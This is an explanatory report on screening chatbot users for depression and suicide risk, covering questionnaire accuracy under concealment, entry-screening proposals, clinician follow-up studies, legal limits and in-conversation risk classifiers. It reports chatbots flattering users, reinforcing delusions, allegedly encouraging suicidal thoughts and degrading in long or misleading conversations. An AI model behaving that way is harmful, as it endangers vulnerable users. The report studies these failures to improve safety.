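Suppose 100,000 adults complete a depression questionnaire, 5% of them have major depression, and the questionnaire has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 93%. The specificity is close to what the American national survey implied. If everyone answers honestly, the questionnaire correctly flags 4,250 people and wrongly flags 6,650, for a PPV of 39%.

If half of the people with depression hide their symptoms well enough to screen negative, sensitivity falls to 42.5%. The number of false positives stays the same, so the PPV falls to 24%.

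| Who conceals | Correctly flagged | False positives | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4,250 | 6,650 | 750 | 39% |
| Half of people with depression | 2,125 | 6,650 | 2,875 | 24% |
| Three-quarters of people with depression | 1,063 | 6,650 | 3,937 | 14% |
| Half of everyone who would screen positive | 2,125 | 3,325 | 2,875 | 39% |

The last row matters because people without major depression can also have reasons to conceal symptoms. A pilot with broken sleep and mild anxiety may score above 10 with honest answers, but may conceal those symptoms to keep their certificate. If would-be false positives conceal as often as people with depression, the PPV doesn't change, but the questionnaire misses nearly four times as many people with depression as it would if everyone answered honestly.

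The French pilots' answers suggest something in between. If 68% of the people with depression who would have screened positive concealed their symptoms, and 50% of the would-be false positives did too, the PPV would be 29%. The questionnaire would find only 1,360 of the 5,000 people with depression.

Concealment also makes a negative result less reassuring. If everyone is honest, a negative result lowers a person's chance of having major depression from 5% to 0.8%. If half of the people with depression conceal it, the chance after a negative result is still 3.2%.

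Avoidance can produce almost the same results as concealment. If half of the people with depression stay away and everyone else answers honestly, the questionnaire again correctly flags 2,125 people and wrongly flags 6,650. An organisation would see 9.0% of people screen positive, compared with 8.8% if those who stayed away had instead taken part and concealed their symptoms. It could not tell from its figure which had happened. Both figures are below the 10.9% expected if everyone took part and answered honestly, so the organisation might conclude that its users were healthier than average.

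An ordinary accuracy study might not detect concealment. Research participants often have little to lose by being honest, so the study may overestimate how sensitive the questionnaire would be when the answers could affect someone's job. If honesty has consequences in the study too, people may hide the same symptoms from the interviewer that they hid on the questionnaire. The researchers would then count them as healthy and the questionnaire's negative result as correct.

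People can also exaggerate their symptoms. In *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders*, some of the British military staff interviewed worried that personnel would mask symptoms or give misleading answers that produced false positives. Exaggeration lowers the PPV and is most likely where a positive result brings a benefit, such as time off or faster treatment.

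### People who do answer honestly

Many people tell the truth even when it could have serious consequences. At the southeastern medical centre, hundreds of adults in one year told staff that they were currently having thoughts of killing themselves, although an honest answer could lead to admission to a psychiatric ward. Concealment on the scale seen among soldiers and pilots is therefore not inevitable, but nobody knows how many other patients hid such thoughts.

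Some people disclose more to a device than to a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi, an expert quoted in the article, blamed the way clinicians ask ("the problem is us"). That may be part of the explanation, but suicidal thoughts can also come and go within a day, so some people who denied them by phone may have been describing how they felt at that moment.

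The British military staff also thought that a computer questionnaire was an appropriate and non-threatening way to ask about mental health, and that screening could encourage personnel to talk about it more openly. But a computer only removes the discomfort of telling another person. It doesn't change what happens to the answers afterwards. If the regulator receives the answers either way, a pilot has as much reason to conceal depression on a computer questionnaire as from a doctor.

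### What carries over to an online service

The figures from soldiers and pilots can't simply be applied to chatbot users. Few people's careers depend on access to a chatbot, and a user at home has no commanding officer. Someone who uses a chatbot without giving their real name may be as candid as the soldiers who took the anonymous survey.

But concealment and avoidance are much easier online. A pilot can't fly for an airline without a medical certificate, and the examiner meets them in person. A chatbot user who is refused because of their answers may be able to open another account, answer differently the second time, or move to a competitor that doesn't screen its users. Even a weak motive could therefore lead many people to conceal their symptoms or leave.

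Whether people answer honestly probably depends more on the consequences than on whether the form is on paper or on a screen. Users have little reason to lie if a company responds to a positive result only by showing a helpline number. If it blocks them or contacts the police, they have more reason to hide symptoms, as pilots do in medical examinations. Privacy concerns apply most directly to chatbots, since BetterHelp was also an online service, and a company that holds a user's email address and payment details can't honestly call their answers anonymous.

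Explaining the consequences in advance would reassure users who imagine something worse than what would really happen, as some of the therapy clients did. But if the consequences were severe, explaining them would have the opposite effect. For example, if a company told users it would exclude anyone with suicidal thoughts, they would know they could avoid exclusion by hiding such thoughts.

A company could measure at least part of this effect among its own users. It could tell a randomly chosen group that their answers will affect their access, truthfully tell the rest that theirs won't, and compare what share of each group screens positive. If 11% screened positive when their access wasn't at stake and 6% did when it was, the questionnaire would be missing almost half of the people it would otherwise have flagged. The company would also need to count how many people in each group left without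 answering.

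## Screening people before they may use a chatbot

Some psychiatrists want chatbot companies to screen people and turn away the most vulnerable. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ms Ramos, wrote that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients", meaning that these patients should not use chatbots because the harm is likely to outweigh the benefit. They also called for screening tools to filter out people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violent thoughts and several other traits.

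### The case for entry screening

Frances and Ramos argue that chatbots agree with users too readily because companies design them to keep people engaged. Such agreement may comfort someone under everyday stress, but it is dangerous for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. *AI driven psychosis* (2025), a feature in the BMJ, reports that several American teenagers died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, and that their parents allege the chatbots encouraged or worsened their suicidal thoughts. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm.

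A chatbot reply that is harmless to most people can harm a few. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that a drug cartel is after them. Advice to call the police or go into hiding is sensible if the threat is real, but it can deepen the fear of someone with paranoid schizophrenia because it treats the delusion as true. A chatbot usually has only the text to go on, so asking users about psychosis beforehand would give the company some of the missing information.

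Asking beforehand is also normal in medicine. Doctors ask about allergies before prescribing a drug, although most patients have none, and hardly anyone objects.

For entry screening to be justified, though, four things have to be true:

- The questionnaire finds the people whom a chatbot would harm.
- Chatbots do those people more harm than good.
- Turning them away or sending them elsewhere leaves them better off.
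- The cost to everyone else is acceptable.

### What a company could do with a positive result

People who propose screening have very different responses to a positive result in mind. The harshest is to refuse access. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an app called Clare R does something similar during use. When the app detects a safety concern, it directs the person to crisis services and blocks further use. A company could instead require the person to speak to a clinician before continuing.

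Another possibility is to let everyone in but change how the chatbot behaves with people who screen positive. *Suggested Safety Framework*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, proposed asking everyone at registration about a history of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or psychosis. People who said yes would get warnings, limits on session length and stronger crisis measures. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls disclaimers and redirects "insufficient". The foundation wants chatbots to take young people in crisis through a safety plan and send them a caring message one to three days later.

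The mildest response is to offer resources, such as a helpline number. Doctors' leaders want Congress to require all chatbots to identify suicidal thoughts and refer people to help immediately, according to the AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health*. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a list compiled for a wellbeing app, counts twelve laws in eleven states that already require companion chatbots to make crisis referrals and disclose that they are AI.

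### Does a questionnaire find the people a chatbot would harm?

Researchers have tested how well the PHQ-9 detects major depression, but a company screening chatbot users needs to identify people who are at risk of being harmed by a chatbot. There is no good evidence that people who score 10 or more are more likely than others to be harmed this way. To find out, a company would have to let in people with all scores, follow them for months, and compare what happened to them.

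Some of the people in greatest danger may have low scores, because many of the reported cases involve delusions and the PHQ-9 has no questions about delusions or mania. A question about past illness would also miss some people. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues describe a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who started using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Within three weeks he was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. They also describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe during long chatbot sessions that she could communicate with her dead brother. Both could truthfully have answered no to the question proposed on OpenAI's forum.

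Other people would answer wrongly without meaning to. Garcia and colleagues point out that some patients lack insight into their illness and deny symptoms they have. For example, someone who is certain that a cartel is after them will not report that belief as a delusion.

A company could screen for more traits, but it would then flag many more people. Frances and Ramos list eight traits, including social isolation and belief in conspiracy theories. Suppose a company had a separate test for each, all with a specificity of 95%, and turned away anyone who tested positive on at least one. If the tests' errors were independent, the company would wrongly turn away 34% of people who had none of the traits.

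### How often do chatbots harm vulnerable users?

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine chatbots by having an AI model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. Each simulated user had a goal, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a false belief or help with a risky plan. Another AI model scored the chatbots' behaviour in 810 conversations from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

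Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. Depression and insecure attachment fell in between. Simulated healthy adults with the same aims got significantly less concerning replies, so the difficulty of the requests cannot fully explain the problem. Clinicians who rated some of the exchanges agreed with the AI's scores slightly more than with each other's, but neither level of agreement was high.

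These results support the idea that vulnerable people get worse replies, but they can't show how often real users come to harm. The simulated users had instructions to make the chatbot fail, which few depressed people try to do, and they could end the conversation once it did.

The chatbots also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average score of 1.02, close to the minimum. The next best, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Companies have since replaced all of these models. A vulnerable person's risk therefore depends heavily on which chatbot they use, and a company can reduce that risk without knowing who is vulnerable.

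The rate at which chatbots harm real users is unknown. The 38 Danish patients were those whose clinicians happened to write about chatbots, so there may have been many more. But the count doesn't show how many other patients used chatbots safely, or how many of the 38 would have become just as ill without one. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues accept that an existing illness may lead people to use chatbots intensively, and that intensive use may also lead to illness. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and others reviewed 119 papers and listed 22 types of harm, but found it unclear how often problems such as excessive agreement occur and how they affect users.

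*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners. Seven in ten were concerned about clients using AI for mental health support, and 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight. Practitioners mostly see people who are already in difficulty, so we can learn little from the poll about users who never needed help.

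### What happened when clinicians called users

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, screened every participant inside Sona, an AI chatbot for psychological wellbeing, and phoned those who screened positive. The researchers' affiliations include the clinical department of Digital Therapeutics, the company that probably makes Sona. They recruited American adults through Prolific and CloudResearch, two websites where people sign up for research studies. The participants had not come to Sona looking for help.

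Everyone completed the PHQ-9 in the app. Before starting, they saw a notice that a member of the clinical team would try to contact them if their answers raised safety concerns. Anyone who reported the thoughts in item 9 on at least several days saw a message with crisis helplines, and the app alerted the clinicians, who phoned and went through the ASQ. Participants could keep using the chatbot without taking the call.

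In April 2026, 81 of 624 people (13%) screened positive. Clinicians first tried to call them after 11 minutes on average, but reached only 25. Of these, 22 agreed to answer the ASQ. Seven screened positive, and none said they were having thoughts of killing themselves at that moment. Two of the seven had attempted suicide in the past.

The other 15 had reported the thoughts in item 9 but answered no to all four ASQ questions. Some may have had vague thoughts that the ASQ doesn't cover. Others may have been less willing to admit their thoughts to a stranger on the phone, as people in an earlier study of app and telephone answers seemed to be.

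These results are very weak evidence about the whole group of 81, because 59 never took the ASQ. The share of the group who would screen positive could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 59 would have screened positive, to 81%, if all of them would have. Finding no acute cases among 22 people is also compatible with a true rate as high as 15%.

In July, the researchers repeated the study with 650 people who had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. This time they also used text messages to reach people and software to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in their conversations.

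| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Positive on item 9 at the start | 81 (13%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| Flagged at any time within 30 days | Not reported | 172 (26.5%) |
| Reached by a clinician | 25 of 81 (31%) | 73 of 172 (42%) |
| Completed ASQ assessments | 22 | 71 |
| Acute positives | 0 | 1 |

In July, 53 people answered the ASQ a total of 71 times. Thirty assessments were negative and 40 were positive but not acute. Fifteen people completed a safety plan.

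The one acute case shows why a company can't assume that people it fails to reach are safe. This person screened positive at the start but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later they screened positive again and replied to a text message, saying that they were having suicidal thoughts and had concrete plans. They declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach their emergency contact. The county crisis service and police arranged a visit, where the person denied intending to kill themselves. They received information about local services and did not go to hospital.

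In the April group, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached kept talking to Sona, and they had 444 more conversations. A positive result and an unanswered call therefore did not stop most of them from using it, but their continued use does not show that they were well.

The study shows that a team can run such a system, with alerts reaching clinicians who respond quickly. It had no control group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any harm. The results may also differ for people who choose a chatbot because they are distressed. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people who had triggered an alert. Several found the contact reassuring, but it surprised several, including some who remembered the notice. One was uneasy about giving emergency contact numbers to someone who had called "out of the blue".

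Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have hidden suicidal thoughts because they knew about the calls, and that some who didn't answer may have been avoiding contact. They suggest keeping direct calls for people with more serious answers.

### Screening one million adults

Suppose one million adults sign up for a chatbot in a year, and all of them complete the PHQ-9. If they answered like the Americans in the survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, 9.5% of them, or 95,000 people, would score 10 or more. If 4% had major depression and the PHQ-9 detected 80% of those, the 95,000 would include 32,000 people with major depression and 63,000 without. The questionnaire would miss the other 8,000 people with major depression.

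| Response | What happens to the 95,000 people | Full-time clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | All lose the chatbot | None, apart from appeals |
| Require human contact | 29,000 to 40,000 speak to a clinician, and the rest cannot continue | 16 to 18 |
| Change the chatbot's behaviour | All get more cautious replies | None |
| Offer resources | All see a helpline number | None |

The estimate for human contact uses the two reach rates from the Sona study and assumes that clinicians work 1,600 hours a year, spending 30 minutes with each person they reach and 10 minutes trying to reach each of the others. A chatbot with 100 million new users would need 1,600 to 1,800 clinicians. Requiring contact would also, in effect, refuse access to most of the people flagged, because clinicians would never reach 55,000 to 66,000 of them.

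By the action threshold, refusing access does more good than harm only if the average person with depression gains more than about twice as much from being refused as the average false positive loses. That gain could be tiny or negative. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot would seriously harm one in 1,000 users with major depression in a year. Refusing access would prevent 32 of the 40 cases of harm, or one for roughly every 3,000 people turned away. The other eight would occur among people with depression whom the questionnaire had missed. If the chatbot also prevented a crisis for one in 1,000 depressed users, refusing them access would have no net benefit.

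If the aim were to exclude people who will attempt suicide, the ratio would be worse. In the earlier example of 100,000 adults, screening with the suicide scale would turn away about 28 people who would not attempt suicide within a year for each person who would.

Other questionnaires would flag different numbers of users. *The Ability of the Hopkins Symptom Checklist-5 to Identify Generalized Anxiety Disorder* reports that a five-question form flagged 16% of a general population, and about a fifth of those flagged had an anxiety or depressive disorder. At that rate, a company would flag 160,000 of its million users. If it instead flagged everyone who gave a positive answer to item 9, and its users answered like the April group in the Sona study, it would flag 130,000.

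A single screening also goes out of date, since someone who is well when they sign up may be depressed a few months later. If the company screened everyone monthly and 9.5% were positive each time, it would get 1.14 million positive results a year. Following up on all of them would take about 190 to 220 clinicians.

The number of people flagged over a year would depend on how much their scores changed from month to month. If the same people screened positive every month, the total would stay at 95,000. If each result were unrelated to the last, about 700,000 people would screen positive at least once in 12 screenings. In the April group, about half of the people who completed the form again after a month no longer reported the thoughts in item 9. If total PHQ-9 scores changed as quickly, the second screening would flag another 47,500 people, and about half a million would have screened positive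 at least once by the end of the year.

The true figure would probably be lower, because people who have been depressed before are more likely to become depressed again. But a company that permanently banned everyone who screened positive could still lose a large share of its users within a year. Repeated screening makes more sense when the response to a positive result is harmless. In the Sona study, it gave clinicians a second chance to reach the one person with an acute positive result.

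### What people lose when a company turns them away

Refusing to let someone use a chatbot does not give them access to a therapist. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes an adviser with personal experience of mental health problems who said that therapy is expensive and public waiting lists are very long, so a chatbot "feels a lot more accessible". Others on the charity's panel liked that chatbots are private and available at night. A Mental Health UK survey that Samaritans cites found that 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

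Thirty users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said it had helped them avoid suicide, according to Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. The article also cites a study in which 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those users found the advice helpful.

These reports are a reason to take the benefits seriously, but not to assume that chatbots are safe. These users can't know what would have happened without a chatbot, and one that agrees too readily may please the users it harms. Garcia and colleagues note that paranoid patients, for example, may welcome a reply that reinforces their delusion.

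The charity Samaritans also warns that chatbots' safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and cites research in which common models responded worse to intermediate suicide risk than to low or high risk. But it is concerned that removing a chatbot could also do harm, and wants the British regulator to monitor what happens when companies suddenly withdraw chatbots from people who have become attached to them.

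Trials provide little information about the people entry screening would exclude. Glasner and colleagues cite a handful of studies suggesting that AI chatbots built for mental health can improve symptoms. But five of the 21 studies in the review by Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues excluded people with suicidal ideation. One of the five, a trial of the chatbot Therabot, also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. Another research team used the PHQ-9 to exclude people with severe depression or active suicidal ideation from trying a chatbot.

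Excluding suicidal people from an early trial is reasonable because researchers don't yet know whether the chatbot is safe, and the people they turn away lose nothing they already had. Clinicians in the Therabot trial supervised every reply and had to step in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. But a company that refuses people access to a widely used chatbot takes away something they may rely on, and they can easily switch to one with weaker safeguards.

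Even with an accurate questionnaire, nobody will learn whether chatbots help or harm suicidal people if every trial excludes them. Garcia and colleagues propose starting with people who have mild depression or anxiety, under close supervision, and extending use to each new group only after testing chatbots in that group. Regulators could withdraw approval for a group if there were evidence of harm. Garcia and colleagues don't want to rule out chatbots altogether, because some people in distress have no access to a therapist.

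People who are refused a chatbot may not benefit from what they are offered instead. Most of the people clinicians reached in the Sona study were already in treatment, so referring them to treatment would have added little. Adding exercises to the chatbot might not help either. In an interview with Frances in Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside suggested that chatbots could tell suicidal users how other people had survived such thoughts, and teach them skills such as paced breathing. This is a more hopeful idea than exclusion, but paced breathing was part of the online training that increased self-harm in Simon's trial, so companies should test such features before giving them to millions of people.

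### Discrimination law

Refusing people because of their mental health can also be illegal. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits businesses open to the public from using eligibility criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are necessary for providing the service. Federal regulations allow safety requirements only if they are based on actual risks, not on speculation or stereotypes. Major depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia will usually count as disabilities. The law can also protect people whom a business wrongly treats as having a disability, which could include some people with false positive screening results.

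A company would struggle to show that a PHQ-9 cutoff is necessary when most of the people it excludes may not have depression, and nobody has measured how often chatbots harm those who do. The act has an exception for people who pose a direct threat to others, but this would not apply to most people who are depressed or suicidal. American courts disagree about whether the act covers businesses that exist only online, so it may not cover a chatbot at all.

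Britain's Equality Act covers service providers whether or not they have premises. A company that treats someone unfavourably because of something arising from that person's disability must show that doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing suicide is a legitimate aim. Whether exclusion is proportionate would depend on the evidence that it works and on whether a milder measure could achieve as much.

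The same principle applies to exclusions based on a diagnosis. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Holly Dubois calls it "a fallacy" to assume that everyone with bipolar disorder has persistently reduced decision-making ability. She accepts that serious mental illness can temporarily impair judgement, but says that people with such illnesses are underserved and need broader access to care.

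A company that gave only flagged users a more restricted chatbot might face similar legal questions. It could avoid most of them by making the chatbot behave more safely for everyone, which would also protect the 8,000 people with depression whom the questionnaire missed.

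## Detecting risk during a conversation

A company can use software to scan what users write in each chatbot conversation for signs of risk, instead of giving them a questionnaire before they start. If this in-conversation detection finds signs of suicidal thoughts, for example, the company can show a helpline number, change how the chatbot replies, or ask a member of staff to read the conversation.

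### How it works

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of protection in Ash, a mental health chatbot from the New York company Slingshot AI. The company trained the chatbot to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to direct people to a crisis line. A separate classifier (software that sorts text into categories) checks everything the user writes. Its first stage flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then rules out false alarms. If the second stage confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

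After a conversation with Sona, the wellbeing chatbot that Glasner and colleagues studied, a language model reads the transcript and alerts clinicians if it finds suicidal thoughts, current self-harm or a threat to someone else. The alert can lead to a phone call, but it comes too late to change Sona's replies. During the conversation, Sona relies on its instructions to ask directly about safety when several indirect warning signs appear together, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions.

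OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system in which adults can nominate a friend or relative as their contact. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained human reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

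### What a conversation can reveal

Software that checks every conversation may detect when someone becomes suicidal after signing up. In Sona's July group, 39 people who had not screened positive at the start triggered an alert over the next 30 days, either when they retook the questionnaire or through something they told the chatbot.

Detection also stops nobody at the door, so a false positive need not cost anyone the chatbot.

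Some people tell a chatbot things they tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. A questionnaire at sign-up would have helped only if she was already having those thoughts and was willing to admit them on a form.

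The software can also look for problems that the PHQ-9 doesn't cover. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Chatbots gave their worst replies to simulated users with these conditions.

### What it misses

Software can only detect risk from what people write, so it may miss a suicidal person who uses a chatbot for recipes. Of the 284 alerts in Sona's July group, 234 came from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. The two methods therefore seem to find partly different people, and a company that dropped the questionnaire would lose most of those alerts.

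Other people mention their risk indirectly. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) built a test from 600 dialogues that GPT-5 wrote based on real Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals marked where each crisis first became apparent and where it became explicit. In one dialogue, someone says they are "100 days clean", which the professionals marked as a sign of a past crisis. All six models in the published example missed it.

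In another dialogue, most of the models made the opposite mistake and flagged self-harm before the person had explained how they got their wounds. Byun and colleagues scored models using F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 70% when it only had to identify the crises in a dialogue, but 57% when it also had to find the right moment. Companies have released stronger models since.

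Risk is even harder for models to detect in long conversations. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements at different points in therapy transcripts and invented conversations, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians which statements expressed suicidal ideation. Every family of models became less accurate as more conversation came before the statement, while the clinicians' average F1 was 86% both at the start and after 200 turns.

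Eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians after 200 turns, so a decline in accuracy doesn't mean a person would do better. When Kalinich and colleagues repeated the instructions late in a therapy transcript, the leading models typically recovered most of the accuracy they had lost. They recovered much less when the earlier conversation was designed to mislead them.

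The other main objection is privacy. A questionnaire asks about mental health once, but detection software processes everything a person writes, including messages that have nothing to do with their health. Sometimes a person reads those messages too. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a worker who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, and whose team was too small to keep up with the disturbing messages.

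People may write less openly if they know this, just as soldiers and pilots concealed symptoms when an honest answer could have consequences. But some people welcome it. One Sona user told the researchers that the clinician's contact "made me respect the app more" because it showed that someone was monitoring what they told the AI.

### Six cases in 600 conversations

The best evidence from real conversations comes from Ash. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model, which they call the judge, checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge audits finished conversations and is separate from the classifier that triggers Ash's banner.

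Clinicians then read 600 of these conversations, chosen at random, without knowing the judge's results. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). The judge had flagged all six, along with five others.

This gives a PPV of 54.5% and a specificity of 99.2%. That PPV is very good for a base rate of 1%, at which the imaginary test with 90% sensitivity and specificity had a PPV of only 8%. But six cases are too few to estimate reliably what share of cases the judge would miss. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 54% to 100%, and the PPV could be from about 23% to 83%.

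The clinicians read the same text as the judge, so neither could identify a suicidal person who had written about something else. The judge's 100% sensitivity applies only to conversations that contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The 54.5% is the chance that a flagged conversation contains such signs, not that the person will attempt suicide.

### Too many flags to read

At first, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four checks but Ash's live classifier had missed. Of the 10,000 September conversations, they reviewed 276, and 231 of those (84%) contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians could not sustain this workload, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four. This cut the number of conversations to review to 68, of which 33 (49%) were false positives.

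The stricter rule probably reduced safety very little. Among the 318 conversations the judge flagged only once or twice in September, the researchers found none in which a user at risk did not receive crisis resources. Still, an app with a million conversations a month would have sent clinicians 27,600 of them under the first rule and 6,800 under the second.

The live classifier was less reliable than the judge. Across both months, it missed 80 conversations that the judge flagged and in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It detected another 456 conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier missed 15% of the genuine cases that the judge flagged.

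The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed. One user referred to suicidal thoughts and self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which the classifier did not flag, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered help. The three people who got no resources had mentioned self-harm but not suicidal thoughts. One of them later wrote that talking to Ash had made the urge go away.

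Ash's two layers therefore work better together than the classifier would alone, but there are reasons for caution. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the transcripts are private, so outside researchers can't check them. Users who agree to share their data may also write more openly than those who refuse.

### A test without the difficult cases

Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on the dialogues from Byun's team. It raised an alert for all 58 dialogues that contained ongoing, active suicidal ideation, a sensitivity of 100%. It raised no alert for 307 of the 309 comparison dialogues, which had no current crisis and no early warning sign, a specificity of 99.4%.

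These two groups total 367 dialogues, but the full set has 600. If the researchers started with all of them, they left out 233. By their definitions, the omitted dialogues would be those with ambiguous warning signs, a passive wish to be dead, or another current crisis such as domestic violence. A classifier is most likely to raise a false alarm on dialogues like these.

If the classifier had raised an alert for 100 of the 233, its specificity for active suicidal ideation would have been 81% (440 of 542) instead of 99.4%. At a base rate of 1%, the PPV would have fallen from 61% to 5%. The same problem arises when a medical test is evaluated only on very ill and very healthy people.

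The real loss would probably be smaller. Byun's team started from high-risk Reddit posts, so borderline cases are much more common in their dialogues than in ordinary conversations. Sona's classifier also has instructions to report a passive wish to be dead and current self-harm, so many of its alerts on the missing dialogues would have been correct by that standard. The comparison group also included some harder cases. Only 160 of the 600 dialogues contained no sign of any crisis, so at least 149 of the group's 309 must have included a past one.

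In a separate check, clinicians read the available conversations of Sona users who had triggered an alert or reported the thoughts in item 9. They found no further active suicidal ideation that needed an alert. They did not read the conversations of other users, among whom a missed case would be hardest to notice.

### Detection when risk is rarer

People come to Ash to talk about their mental health, so a base rate of 1% is likely higher than in a general-purpose chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no newer estimate of the share at risk. If the share of users is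 still 0.15%, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

The table applies the specificity of Ash's judge to a million conversations at three base rates. The last column shows the PPV if the judge's true sensitivity is at the bottom of its confidence interval.

| Share of conversations with signs of risk | Correctly flagged | False positives | PPV | PPV if sensitivity is 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
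| 1% | 10,000 | 8,333 | 54.5% | 39% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 8,405 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 8,413 | 6% | 3% |

At a prevalence of 0.15%, about 85% of the flags would be false, even though the judge's accuracy is unchanged. Given only the uncertainty about its specificity, the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) could be anywhere from 7% to 33%.

These rows are illustrations, because OpenAI's figures can't be converted into a share of conversations. Someone who mentions a suicide plan in one of their 20 conversations in a week counts as one weekly user at risk, even though the other 19 conversations don't show it. The message figure also covers a wider range of signs than the user figure, so the two can't be compared directly.

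OpenAI's estimates are vulnerable to false positives. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would add 0.1 percentage points, which is two-thirds of the reported 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

The PPV in a general-purpose chatbot might be higher than the table suggests. Most conversations about spreadsheets or holiday plans contain nothing that resembles suicidal thoughts, so they should be easy for software to rule out. With a specificity of 99.9%, the PPV at a prevalence of 0.15% would be 60%. The spectrum effect applies here too, so a company needs to measure specificity on its own conversations.

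A PPV of 15% is high enough to justify showing a helpline number but far too low to justify sending the police. Human review can remove many false positives before anyone takes serious action, but it needs many reviewers. If each of 900 million users had one conversation a week, the judge would flag about 8.9 million conversations weekly. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 24,000 full-time staff.

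A company with that many users has to reserve human review for the most serious cases, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, so it will miss more people whose messages are ambiguous. Notifications can also fail for other reasons. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers did not do what parents expected.

### Spotting distress without giving enough help

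The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. A large test from the same month supports this, although most of the failures it found were less serious than the headline suggests.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set out what a good reply to each should contain, such as naming a particular crisis service. Three AI models marked the replies, and they agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other.

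Models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in about two-thirds of the conversations. In 35% of those, they left out at least one of the resources or safety steps the clinicians wanted. This rate ranged from 16% for the strongest model to 70% for the weakest.

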